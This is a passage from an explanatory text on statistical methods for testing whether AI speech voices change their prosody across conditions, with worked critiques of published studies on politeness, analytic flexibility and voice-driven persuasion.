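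Published papers don't always give enough detail to check this. *Speak Your Mind* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2025) used a mixed-effects model to compare the voice quality of spoken prompts with that of speech models' continuations. The main text doesn't specify the random effects, so a reader can't tell whether the analysis let the effects vary between prompts.

The cluster bootstrap needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. A program draws 20 scripts at random from the 20 in the experiment, putting each one back after drawing it, so some scripts can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a script, it includes all of that script's recordings. It then calculates the average difference for the new set and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Zhou and Wu resampled whole requests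 in this way for their audit of voice descriptors, although the 60 requests for each system and descriptor weren't fully independent because they shared six voices and ten texts.

With few clusters, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. If the script differences follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 93% of the time with 20 scripts and about 85% with five.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. The labels "leaving" and "staying" would then be interchangeable within each script, and swapping them would only change the sign of that script's difference. A program flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one. With 20 scripts there are 2²⁰, or about a million,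 sign patterns, but a random sample of 10,000 is enough. The program has to flip each script as a whole, because shuffling the 200 recordings individually would treat them as independent again. The test can also mislead if the average effect is zero but the script differences are strongly lopsided, for example when pitch falls a lot in a few scripts and rises slightly in all the others.

Whichever method the evaluator chooses, it has to test the comparison that the claim is about. Suppose that "leaving" lowers the pitch by 0.6 semitones compared with no instruction (p ≈ 0.035), and an ordinary instruction, "The customer is on the phone", lowers it by 0.4 (p ≈ 0.15). The two instructions differ by 0.2 semitones, and if the standard error of that comparison is also 0.26, its p-value is about 0.46. The evidence therefore doesn't show that mentioning a cancellation matters more than mentioning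 a phone, even though only "leaving" differs significantly from no instruction.

### When there are only a few voices

A commercial system may offer only a few preset voices, and the effect of a condition can vary between voices as it does between scripts. If τ_v is the standard deviation of the effect across voices and V is the number of voices, the variance has an additional term, τ_v²/V. With two voices and a τ_v of 0.5 semitones, the standard error is at least √(0.25/2) ≈ 0.35 semitones, however many scripts the evaluator records.

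None of the usual methods can generalise well from three voices:

- A paired test on the three voice averages needs a t of 4.30 for significance, compared with 2.09 for 20 scripts.
- A mixed-effects model has to estimate τ_v from three values. Even if it measured each voice's effect perfectly, its estimate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 192% of the true value. The software often estimates τ_v as zero, and then calculates the standard error as if all voices reacted alike.
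- A bootstrap over voices will exclude zero whenever all three voices move in the same direction. If the average effect is zero and each voice is equally likely to go up or down, that happens 25% of the time.
- A permutation test over voices can't give a p-value below 2/2³ = 0.25.

With six voices, a permutation test can reach p = 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03, but only if all six move in the same direction.

An evaluator with three voices can instead report the effect in each voice, test it across scripts, and limit the claim to those voices. That is often enough. If customers can hear only those three presets, the evaluator doesn't need to generalise to other voices.

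### Testing many features

An evaluator may measure speed, pauses, pitch, loudness and voice quality, then report that the voice changed if any of them differs significantly between conditions. If the condition has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14% for three features, 34% for eight and 99% for the 88 features of eGeMAPS.

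*Researcher degrees of freedom in phonetic research* (Roettger, 2019) simulated this problem with 10,000 artificial datasets. Each imitated a study comparing stressed and unstressed syllables in 64 speakers. The data for both kinds of syllable came from the same distribution, so every significant result was false. Testing three measures gave at least one significant result in 14.6% of datasets. Testing one measure with and without an irrelevant extra variable (whether the speaker had accented the word) gave 11.9%. Combining the two practices gave 31.5%.

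Correlated features still need correction. When Roettger repeated the simulation with correlations of 0.5 between the three measures, the false-positive rate for the combined search fell only from 31.5% to 28%.

The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, n. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds more real effects. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts that feature and all the remaining ones as non-significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the features are correlated.

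The false discovery rate is a more lenient standard. It is the expected share of false positives among the features that the evaluator reports as significant. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05·i/n. The evaluator finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and counts that feature and all those above it in the list as significant. It works for independent features and for many kinds of positive correlation. Here is how the two methods would treat a made-up set of eight results:

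| Feature | p-value | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Average pause | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Mean F0 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Level | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Standard deviation of F0 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| H1–H2 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.300 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Cepstral peak prominence | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

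Without correction for multiple tests, six features are significant. Five remain significant after controlling the false discovery rate, three with Holm's method and two with Bonferroni's. Holm's method suits a public accusation, where one false finding could do harm. For a first survey of many features, controlling the false discovery rate is suitable as long as the evaluator retests the significant features on new recordings.

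Holm's method can be too strict when features are closely related. If two features are nearly interchangeable, as speech rate and duration are for a fixed script, the evaluator should choose one before testing. A permutation test can account for subtler correlations. Each time the program flips the sign of a script's difference between conditions, it does so for all features together, then records the largest t, ignoring signs. A feature's observed t is significant if its size exceeds 95% of these maxima. Two features that always move together also do so in the permutations, so including both barely raises the threshold for significance.

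### Showing that two conditions sound alike

A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are the same. OpenAI called GPT-Live-1's lower emotional reliance score on real recordings statistically insignificant, but a test with too few recordings can miss a real decline. To support a claim of no difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test.

The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is less than the margin and one of whether it is greater than minus the margin. Both must be significant at the 5% level to show equivalence. The evaluator can check this by seeing whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

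Suppose the margin is 0.5 semitones and the measured difference is 0.1, with the same standard error of 0.26 over 20 scripts. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.71). But the 90% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.56, which extends past the margin, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence either. With only 20 scripts, the equivalence test would succeed in showing equivalence less than a fifth of the time even if the true difference were zero. Using about 50 scripts would raise that to about 80%. Claims of no difference may therefore need more data than claims of a difference. The evaluator also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two conditions are equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

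### Forty-six analyses of one dataset

All the methods so far assume that the evaluator knows what to measure. In *Multidimensional Signals and Analytic Flexibility*, Coretta, Casillas and colleagues (2023) tested how much depends on that choice by giving the same recordings to many teams of speech researchers. In the recordings, 30 German speakers told a partner to move a cube onto one of several coloured objects on a screen. Some objects had a typical colour, such as an orange mandarin, and others had an unusual one, such as a yellow cherry. Each speaker produced 30 relevant sentences, 900 in all. The teams had to determine whether speakers change how they sound to signal an unusual colour.

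Forty-six teams submitted analyses, and the organisers could extract comparable effect sizes from 33 of them. Those 33 teams defined their acoustic measurements in 55 different ways and their statistical models in 52, and no two of their 119 analyses were the same. About 37% of the analyses used F0, 33% duration, 15% intensity and 13% vocal tract resonances. Some teams measured a single vowel and others a whole word or sentence. According to the study's supplementary materials, only one analysis from all 46 teams measured a pause.

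Thirteen of the 33 teams (39%) reported at least one reliable effect. The estimates ranged from −0.7 to 1.01 standard deviations. For vowel length, that would mean from 23 milliseconds shorter to 34 milliseconds longer in unusual combinations. Coretta and colleagues combined the results and found an average effect close to zero, with a 95% range from −0.026 to 0.016.

The full range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement, because it mixes different measures. If a speaker lengthened a vowel and lowered its pitch, one team could correctly report a positive effect and another a negative one. But teams also disagreed when they measured nearly the same thing. Five teams measured F0 in the noun and compared the same categories of combination, and their estimates ran from −0.35 to 0.19 standard deviations. Their analyses differed in details such as whether they used the mean, minimum or maximum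 F0, and which random effects they included.

Coretta and colleagues argue that the results are worrying whether or not speakers really signal unusual combinations, because either 39% of teams found an effect that doesn't exist, far above the usual 5% false-positive rate, or 61% missed a real one. The comparison with 5% is somewhat unfair, because the teams reported 192 estimates, or about six each. With six independent tests per team, around a quarter of the teams would find at least one false effect by chance. Some of the remaining excess may come from the teams' statistical models. Only 29% of the linear models had random slopes, while 62% had random intercepts alone and 9% had no random effects, so many of the reported standard errors may have been too small.

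The teams' estimates had no clear relation to their experience, their prior belief in the effect or the ratings other teams gave their methods. Most of the variation was between individual analyses, including those by the same team. The standard deviation between analyses was 0.11 to 0.14 standard units, compared with at most 0.04 between teams. For the duration of a single speech sound, the variation between analyses amounts to about 7 to 14 milliseconds in either direction, as large as some effects that phoneticians have debated for decades.

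The study's design probably produced more variety than ordinary research would. The question was vague, and teams had little reason to avoid unusual methods because every analyst became a co-author whatever the result. Still, "Does the agent sound different to customers who want to leave?" is about as vague as the study's question. One evaluator could reasonably measure the mean pitch of whole replies and find no difference, while another could measure the pause before the price and find a large effect.

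### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

A correction such as Holm's works only if the evaluator knows how many tests to count. It doesn't cover the pause thresholds, pitch trackers and exclusion rules that someone tried and dropped. Roettger thinks such choices are mostly unintentional, since people easily convince themselves that the analysis that gives the result they prefer is also the most justified.

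For part of their study, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues started with models that included interactions between voice quality, gender and system, then removed non-significant interactions step by step. This procedure is common and makes the results easier to read, but the p-values from the final model aren't adjusted for the data-dependent choices of which interactions to remove.

Preregistration limits this freedom. The evaluator records the plan in a publicly time-stamped document before collecting the data. For a voice comparison, the plan would name the features, the software and its settings, the scripts, the rules for discarding recordings, the statistical model, the correction for multiple tests and any equivalence margin. It can also include a decision tree that specifies, for instance, which random effect to drop if the software can't fit the full model. The evaluator may still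 explore the data afterwards, but reports anything found that way as a hypothesis for a new test.

A preregistered analysis can still be a poor one. Coretta and colleagues note that preregistration has limited value as long as no theory specifies which acoustic measure should change. Two evaluators could preregister different measures in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

Separate calibration data can help with this problem, and they are much cheaper to get from a speech model than from human speakers. The evaluator can record ten scripts and explore them freely to choose features and thresholds, then fix every setting, record 20 new scripts and run the analysis once. Zhou and Wu similarly set their thresholds and scales on calibration requests and applied them unchanged to the rest. The two sets have to contain different scripts, because new recordings of the old scripts would repeat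 any peculiarity that influenced the choice of features.

The evaluator can also test the procedure by recording the baseline twice and comparing the two sets. If more than about 5% of such comparisons are significant, something is wrong with the processing or the test. But this check won't reveal missing random slopes, because identical conditions have no effect that could vary from script to script.

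When several analyses are equally defensible, the evaluator can run them all, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Two pitch trackers, three pause thresholds and two ways of excluding failed recordings make 12 combinations. If the agent speaks more slowly to departing customers in all 12, the result doesn't depend on those choices. If it does so in only four, the evaluator can look for the choice that those four have in common.

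## Do AI voices slow down when asked to be polite?

People often speak more slowly when they're being polite. *Do AI voices follow social nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial text-to-speech systems do the same. It lists the averages, standard deviations and t-values for every voice, so readers can recalculate most of the results.

The researchers used 11 preset voices from Google's AI Studio and 11 from OpenAI. Each voice read the same script, in which the speaker greets a student and asks them to fill out a questionnaire. The researchers instructed the systems to read it either "politely and formally" or "casually and informally". They recorded each voice ten times under each instruction, in random order, for a total of 440 recordings. They regenerated the flawed recordings (under 1%), then measured the length of each file.

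All 22 voices took longer when instructed to be polite. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for all 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices. In a second experiment, 195 people tried to tell a polite recording from a casual one. Their answers matched the intended tone 83% of the time for Google's voices and 68% for OpenAI's.

### The speed columns are upside down

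The published tables give each voice's average under the heading "syllables per second". Google's voice Aoede averages 0.280 when polite and 0.241 when casual. Taken literally, these figures mean that the polite voice is faster and takes more than nine minutes to read the 154-syllable script (154/0.280 = 550 seconds).

The columns actually hold seconds per syllable. At 0.280 seconds each, 154 syllables take 43.1 seconds. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, gives a matching 43.14 seconds for Aoede's polite speech. The correct rates are 154/43.14 ≈ 3.6 syllables a second for polite speech and 154/37.07 ≈ 4.2 for casual speech. The conclusion that polite speech was slower still holds, but anyone who copied the columns into another analysis as speech rates would reverse the effect.

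Rabin and colleagues also call the script a 105-word passage, but the printed text has 117 words. Based on the 117-word count, Google's voices averaged 154 words a minute when polite and 193 when casual, and OpenAI's averaged 198 and 213. OpenAI's voices were slightly faster when polite than Google's were when casual, so an evaluator would need to know the system to recognise the polite style from speed alone.

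The length of a file doesn't show whether the voice spoke the words more slowly or paused for longer. The script has 14 punctuation marks before the final full stop. If OpenAI's voices paused for an extra 0.18 seconds at each one, that would explain their entire average slowdown of 2.5 seconds. Pauses alone are a less plausible explanation for Google's average slowdown of 9.3 seconds, which would require an extra 0.67 seconds at each mark. The recordings are public, so another researcher could settle this with forced alignment.

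### Holm's correction for OpenAI's voices

Onyx has the smallest t-value of OpenAI's voices (1.15), so it should have the largest p-value. But its published adjusted p-value is 0.133, smaller than the 0.172 for Alloy, whose t-value is 1.42.

To adjust the p-values, a researcher multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, here 11, the next smallest by 10, and so on down to 1. The researcher then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match that one. The table shows the adjustment for the six OpenAI voices with the smallest t-values. The tests are one-tailed, as in Rabin and colleagues' analysis, so they count only slowing as evidence. The other five voices have adjusted p-values below 0.001.

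| Voice | t | One-tailed p | Multiplier | Recalculated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 3.44 | 0.0015 | 6 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Ballad | 3.19 | 0.0025 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Shimmer | 2.70 | 0.0073 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Coral | 2.12 | 0.024 | 3 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Alloy | 1.42 | 0.086 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| Onyx | 1.15 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.173 | 0.133 |

Onyx's value before the final step is 0.133, which is lower than Alloy's, so the final step should raise it to 0.173. Rabin and colleagues apparently left out that step. The other small discrepancies are consistent with rounding the p-values to three decimals before multiplying them (for Verse, 0.001 × 6 = 0.006). These differences don't change the count of eight significant voices.

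Using a one-tailed test changes the number of significant voices. With two-tailed tests, Shimmer's adjusted p-value is 0.0147 × 4 ≈ 0.059, which leaves seven. A one-tailed test is defensible here because earlier work on people predicted the direction, but the researchers mention preregistration only for the listening experiment. The overall result doesn't depend on Shimmer. If each of OpenAI's 11 voices were equally likely to speed up or slow down, all 11 would change in the same direction only about 0.1% of the time (2/2¹¹).

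### Is the effect larger than in people?

Rabin and colleagues compared their results with those in *An Association Between Speech Rate and Politeness* (Nussinson, Dahbash and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 73 Hebrew-speaking women each recorded a request to a student in either a polite or a casual style. The polite recordings averaged 29.66 seconds and the casual ones 27.94 seconds.

The comparison uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For people, d was 0.66. It was higher for 20 of the 22 AI voices, reaching 4.24 for Google's Charon. Rabin and colleagues suggest that AI may slow down to be polite more consistently than people do, and perhaps exaggerate it.

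But the human standard deviation, about 2.6 seconds, includes the differences between habitually fast and slow readers. Each AI standard deviation excludes them because it comes from ten renditions by a single voice. OpenAI's Nova slowed by 3.54 seconds, and its renditions had a standard deviation of only 0.84 seconds, which gives a d of 4.2. Dividing the same 3.54 seconds by the human standard deviation gives 1.3.

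The mismatch can reverse a comparison. OpenAI's Ballad took 5.3% longer when polite, less than the 6.2% for people, but its d is 1.43. Alloy took 8.3% longer, but its d is only 0.64 because its recordings varied so much.

The simplest remedy is to compare the slowdowns as percentages. The table uses the averages in seconds from Rabin and colleagues' preprint. In the intervals for the AI systems, each voice counts as one observation.

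| Group | Polite (seconds) | Casual (seconds) | Polite longer by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.66 | 27.94 | 6.2% | 1.8% to 10.5% |
| OpenAI voices | 35.46 | 32.93 | 7.7% | 6.1% to 9.2% |
| Google voices | 45.66 | 36.34 | 25.6% | 20.5% to 30.8% |

These are increases in duration. In words per minute, the falls are 5.8%, 7.1% and 20.4%.

OpenAI's average is slightly above the human one, but its interval lies inside the human interval, so the data don't show that OpenAI's voices slow down more than people do. Google's voices do seem to slow down more than people. Even the one that changed least, Orus, took 14.5% longer, and Charon took 48% longer. The two studies differed in language, script and timing method (Nussinson and colleagues timed from the first sound to the last, excluding silence at the ends of the file). Those differences could easily hide or create a gap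 of one or two percentage points, but probably not one of 19 points.

Another remedy is to imitate the design of the human study by imagining one recording from each of many voices. The spread then includes variation both between renditions and between voices. For OpenAI, the two variances are about 4.0 and 0.5, so the standard deviation is √4.5 ≈ 2.1 seconds and d is 2.53/2.1 ≈ 1.2. (This assumes the standard deviation of 2.90 printed for Ash's polite recordings is a misprint for 0.90, which fits its t-value.) The same calculation gives about 2.3 for Google. Both are still above 0.66, but a company picks its preset voices, and they may differ less in speed than 73 strangers do. A better comparison would have each person read the message ten times in each style, so researchers could calculate d within one speaker for both people and machines.

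### What the listeners recognised

In the listening experiment, each participant heard one polite and one casual recording by the same voice, and dragged each into a box labelled with its style. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers used five voices from each company. They report 20 versions of the test, which is consistent with using one pair of recordings per voice, shown in both left-right orders.

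The 97 people who heard OpenAI's voices therefore judged only five pairs. If each voice counts as one observation, the average for OpenAI is 69%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 85%. For Google it is 82%, with an interval from 73% to 92%. Both intervals are still above chance, but the lower end of OpenAI's is only slightly above it.

Listeners matched OpenAI's Ash voice as intended 89% of the time, Verse 74%, Coral 63%, Nova 62% and Sage 55%. Only Ash and Verse were significantly above chance. Yet Nova had slowed down the most of OpenAI's voices, by 11.3% on average, compared with 7.7% for Ash. This suggests that listeners relied on something besides speed, such as intonation, but the evidence is weak because each voice had about 20 listeners and the chosen pair of recordings may not have been typical of the voice. The recordings could differ in any aspect of prosody, so the experiment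 can't show which one listeners used.

Nussinson and colleagues isolated the effect of speed by playing 102 Hebrew speakers the same Finnish messages at two speeds, using software that changes the tempo without changing the pitch. The participants, none of whom understood Finnish, matched the slower version with politeness in 75% of pairs. The slower versions took between 22% and 36% longer than the faster ones. Google's average slowdown falls within that range, so speed alone could plausibly have made its voices sound polite. OpenAI's average slowdown is about a third of the smallest difference in the Finnish test, and there is no comparable evidence for a slowdown that small.

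Nussinson and colleagues cite a study of Japanese in which politeness ratings rose as speech slowed, then fell once it became too slow. Charon's readings were 48% longer, which might be past that point, but the listening test didn't include Charon.

### Politeness, formality and a missing baseline

The experiment provides good evidence that these 22 voices read this script more slowly when told to be polite and formal than when told to be casual and informal. It had no neutral instruction, so the voices may have kept their usual pace when polite and sped up when casual. Adding a plain reading of the script would show whether they did.

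The instructions also combined politeness with formality. A researcher could separate them by adding a polite but informal condition, such as a friend asking for a favour, and a formal but not especially polite one, such as a news announcement. If the voices slowed down only in the formal conditions, the slowing would be linked to formality rather than politeness.

All ten renditions in each condition used the same words, so treating them as evidence about other scripts would be pseudoreplication. A request is also a special case, because politeness matters more when the speaker is asking for something. A voice that slows down when told to be polite might not slow down when it apologises unprompted as a customer-service agent.

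Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that they used one script, few style instructions and one measure of prosody, and that politeness also depends on pitch, intonation and volume. They recommend testing more languages and social situations, and asking the systems directly how speed relates to politeness, then comparing their answers with their speech.

They claim more broadly that the systems picked up the link from human speech without anyone programming it, and they call this pattern-matching rather than an understanding of politeness. That's a reasonable guess, but the makers did design these systems to change speed on request. OpenAI's *text to speech* guide lists "speed of speech" among the things a prompt can control, and by September 2025 Google's *Speech generation (text-to-speech)* guide described pace in the same way. Neither list mentions politeness, but the systems could have learned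 the link from labels if their training data included recordings labelled something like "formal, measured delivery". The experiment can't distinguish this from learning it through ordinary speech.

Repeating the study exactly is becoming difficult. Rabin and colleagues don't name the model versions, but the dates suggest that the OpenAI recordings came from the March 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-tts. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down on 23 July 2026 and the remaining version on 6 January 2027. Google's newer Gemini 3.8 speech models treat the input text strictly as a transcript and take style instructions in a separate field, according to Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* guide. If a researcher pasted in the original prompt, the voice might read the instruction aloud.

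## How large must a difference be to matter to a listener?

A large enough experiment can make almost any difference statistically significant. In the phone agent's pitch test, 20 scripts gave a standard error of 0.26 semitones. With 2,000 scripts it would be about 0.026, and a drop of 0.06 semitones would count as significant. That drop would lower a 200 Hz voice by 0.7 Hz, which nobody would hear. An evaluator needs evidence about listeners as well as recordings to find out whether a difference matters.

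### The smallest difference people can hear

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that listeners detect at a success rate the researcher chooses, often 75% where guessing would give 50%. Listeners sometimes detect smaller changes, so a difference below the JND may still be audible.

The JND for tempo is about 5%. Quené (2007), in *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech*, asked listeners to compare recordings of several speakers after he had altered the tempo with software. *A Study of Rate Discrimination of Time-Compressed Speech*, by Stifelman, found that the threshold rises as speech gets faster. The bank agent's 8% slowdown is above 5%, so a listener who heard both versions could probably tell them apart, but might not hear what the slowdown was meant to convey. In the politeness listening test, people didn't reliably recognise the polite version of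 OpenAI's Nova voice, although it had slowed by 11% on average.

Estimates of the just-noticeable difference (JND) in pitch vary almost threefold. Re, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences for Very Low and Very High Voice Pitch in Humans*, found a JND of 4.1%, or 0.7 semitones. *Prelingually Deaf Children With Cochlear Implants Show Better Perception of Voice Cues* cites earlier work that found 1.95 semitones for people with normal hearing. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, altered the pitch of a Mandarin sentence. In the condition where listeners were least sensitive, the threshold was equivalent to about 2 semitones for a 120 Hz voice and 1.5 for a 220 Hz voice.

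Differences in method explain some of this spread. Re and colleagues' eight listeners each compared around 2,000 pairs of vowels, which gave them a lot of practice with very simple sounds. The study by He and colleagues used a whole sentence and set the threshold at the size of change that drew 85% "different" responses. Each listener completed 72 trials, which equals 18 sizes of change times two acoustic properties times two voices, so no trials were left for identical recordings. A listener who tended to answer "different" would therefore have seemed more sensitive than they were.

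Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, played listeners the same short sentence twice and found a median JND of 2.0 dB for level. All 41 listeners had some hearing loss, but the threshold didn't depend on their age or degree of hearing loss, so it may be similar for people with normal hearing.

All of these thresholds come from people who heard two versions in quick succession and were listening for a difference. A customer who calls once hears only one version and would probably need a larger change to notice anything unusual.

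An evaluator can use a JND as the margin in an equivalence test, or compare it with a confidence interval. The phone agent's pitch fell by 0.6 semitones in the "leaving" condition, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.15. The whole interval is below the stricter threshold of 2 semitones, so by that threshold the average change is too small to notice. The interval includes Re and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 semitones, so by that threshold the average change may or may not be noticeable.

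The average also doesn't show how much single replies vary. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the effect has a standard deviation of 1 semitone across scripts, and renditions of the same script also have a standard deviation of 1 semitone. The difference between one random "leaving" recording and one "staying" recording of the same script then has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.7 semitones. The "leaving" recording would be lower in about 64% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the condition had no effect. This percentage is easier to interpret than a p-value and doesn't depend on how many recordings the evaluator makes.

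Listeners need a larger pitch change to hear emphasis on a single word than the thresholds for a whole voice suggest. In *Prominence and Expectation in Speech and Music*, 30 listeners rated how strongly pitch jumps of different sizes conveyed focus or surprise. On average, they began to hear focus at 4 semitones and surprise at 7. If the phone agent's pitch rises by 2 semitones on "tonight", a customer may well hear the rise without taking it as emphasis.

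### Hearing a difference and responding to it

Re and colleagues also asked people which of two voices sounded more feminine, masculine or attractive. The table gives the pitch difference at which listeners made the typical choice 75% of the time. Four people judged each trait.

| Judgement | Difference needed | In semitones |
|---|---|---|
| Which voice is higher | 4.1% | 0.7 |
| Which woman's voice is more feminine | 5.6% | 0.9 |
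| Which man's voice is more masculine | 6.5% | 1.1 |
| Which man's voice is more attractive | 8.8% | 1.5 |
| Which woman's voice is more attractive | 18.2% | 2.9 |

Men consistently preferred the higher of two women's voices only when the pitch difference was more than four times the JND. Women usually preferred the lower of two men's voices, but not when it was below about 96 Hz. So an evaluator can't assume that doubling an acoustic change doubles its effect on listeners, or even that the effect stays in the same direction.

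He and colleagues found much stronger reactions. They raised or lowered the pitch of ten voices by their threshold, and 90 people rated them on seven-point scales for attractiveness, aggressiveness or flirtatiousness. Each step changed the ratings by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Changing the spacing of the vocal tract's resonances by 8%, which makes a speaker sound larger or smaller, changed the ratings by 2.3 to 2.8 points. At 2.8 points a step, the versions with wider and narrower spacing would differ by 5.6 points out of a possible 6.

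These effects are surprisingly large for changes chosen to be just clearly audible. The raters heard the same sentence from the same speakers in several versions, which probably drew their attention to the manipulation. The results are still a reason to measure resonances as well as pitch, especially if a condition might have switched the speaker.

### Comparing a voice with human conversation

With human norms, an evaluator can tell whether a voice is unusual even without a second condition to compare it with. Hallur and colleagues built such norms from the Seamless Interaction dataset, which has more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face English conversation between pairs of people. The table gives the median for one speaker in one conversation and the range covering the middle half of the recordings. The pitch figures use the trimmed values described earlier.

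| Measure | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F0 | 157 Hz | 120–199 Hz |
| Standard deviation of F0 | 20.8 Hz | 13.8–30.1 Hz |
| Speech rate | 176 words a minute | 156–196 |
| Articulation rate | 238 words a minute | 216–260 |
| Share of time in pauses | 26% | 22–30% |
| Average pause | 0.58 seconds | 0.52–0.66 seconds |

To check a system's voice, the evaluator extracts the same measures from its recordings and chooses a comparable group of human speakers. The evaluator then converts each measure to a percentile within that group and flags any below the 5th or above the 95th. Reporting separate percentiles instead of a single score lets a developer see, for example, that the voice pauses too little but has normal pitch.

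By design, these limits should flag about 10% of ordinary human recordings. Hallur and colleagues tested this on speakers they hadn't used to set the limits. They compared a pooled reference, which included everyone, with references matched to the speaker's sex, arousal (how energetic they sounded) or dominance (how assertive). A model estimated all three from the voice. For arousal and dominance, they divided the recordings into six equal groups.

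| Human speech checked | Flagged with pooled reference | Flagged with matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch variation, low arousal | 21.1% | 10.2% |
| Pitch variation, high arousal | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| Pitch variation, low dominance | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Speech rate, high arousal | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Share of pauses, high arousal | 13.2% | 10.8% |
| Mean pitch, men | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Mean pitch, women | 8.6% | 8.4% |

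Calm people vary their pitch less, so a pooled reference flags many of them although they sound normal for calm speakers. Matching the reference by arousal lowers the share flagged from 21% to 10%.

For mean pitch, matching didn't bring the rates closer to 10%, but the pooled rates are misleading. The pooled reference flagged 9.8% of men's recordings as too low and only 0.1% as too high, while nearly all the flags on women's recordings were for high pitch. The pooled reference would therefore fail to flag a male voice at 180 Hz, which is far above the male median of 122 Hz but close to the middle of the pooled distribution.

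The matched references for pitch variation have a similar problem, because they match speakers by arousal or dominance but not by sex, and measure variation in hertz. The median standard deviation was 15.0 Hz for men and 27.8 Hz for women, which makes women look 85% more expressive. As a percentage of each group's median pitch, it was about 12% for men and 14% for women. A low-pitched system voice could look monotone in hertz even if its variation was normal for its pitch, so matching by sex as well or using semitones would be safer.

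A flag doesn't prove a fault. If the protocol's seven measures were independent, about half of ordinary human recordings would have at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). The measures overlap, so the real share is probably lower.

A system can also treat people unequally without being flagged. If speech rates follow a bell curve, the bank agent's 150 words a minute is at about the 19th percentile of human conversation and its 138 is at about the 10th. Neither rate would be flagged, although callers with one accent consistently hear the slower one. Human norms can show that a voice is odd, but showing unequal treatment requires comparing the agent's speech between conditions.

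The norms come from one English dataset of face-to-face conversation, so they may not suit other languages or customer-service calls. Trained actors improvised part of the dialogue, and their median standard deviation of F0 was 25.5 Hz, compared with 19.1 Hz for ordinary participants. Hallur and colleagues didn't score any AI system, and they haven't tested whether people notice or dislike the deviations that the protocol flags.

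### Can a synthetic voice change people's choices?

A difference could influence listeners without being audible, and it may have no effect even when it is obvious. The EU's AI Act focuses on the effect on people's decisions. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour, as Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*. Evidence about choices is therefore more useful here than evidence about audibility.

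The most dramatic figure comes from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that voice characteristics changed behaviour by up to 2,027.6%. In the study, 36 young Chinese adults heard synthetic female voices in Mandarin while using a mock shopping site and a question-answering service that gave false information. The researchers compared a neutral voice with authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain ones, each in a normal and an exaggerated version.

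That figure is for the authoritative voice in one shopping task. Participants chose the product that the researchers were promoting 2.9% of the time with the neutral voice, 35.3% with the normal authoritative voice and 61.7% with the exaggerated one. The calculation is:

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276, or +2,027.6%

The increase is 58.8 percentage points. The relative increase is so large because almost nobody chose the product with the neutral voice. The three percentages fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the relative increase would have been about 950%. With one choice in 34, the true baseline could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would make the relative increase about 300%. The change in percentage points is large in all these cases and describes the result much better. When participants had to pick an answer to a question,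 the authoritative voice raised selection of the target from 22.7% to 77.3%, an increase of 54.6 points but a relative increase of only 240.5%.

The results were much weaker and less consistent when Zhang and colleagues measured purchase intentions and trust on seven-point scales. A normal emotional voice raised the intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but an exaggerated one had no significant effect. A normal urgent voice raised it from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated one lowered it to 3.24. The starting values are all for the neutral voice, but they range from 2.88 to 3.50 across the emotional, friendly and urgent comparisons. That spread of 0.62 is almost as large as the biggest increase, 0.64, so differences in the texts or participants may explain some of the apparent effects.

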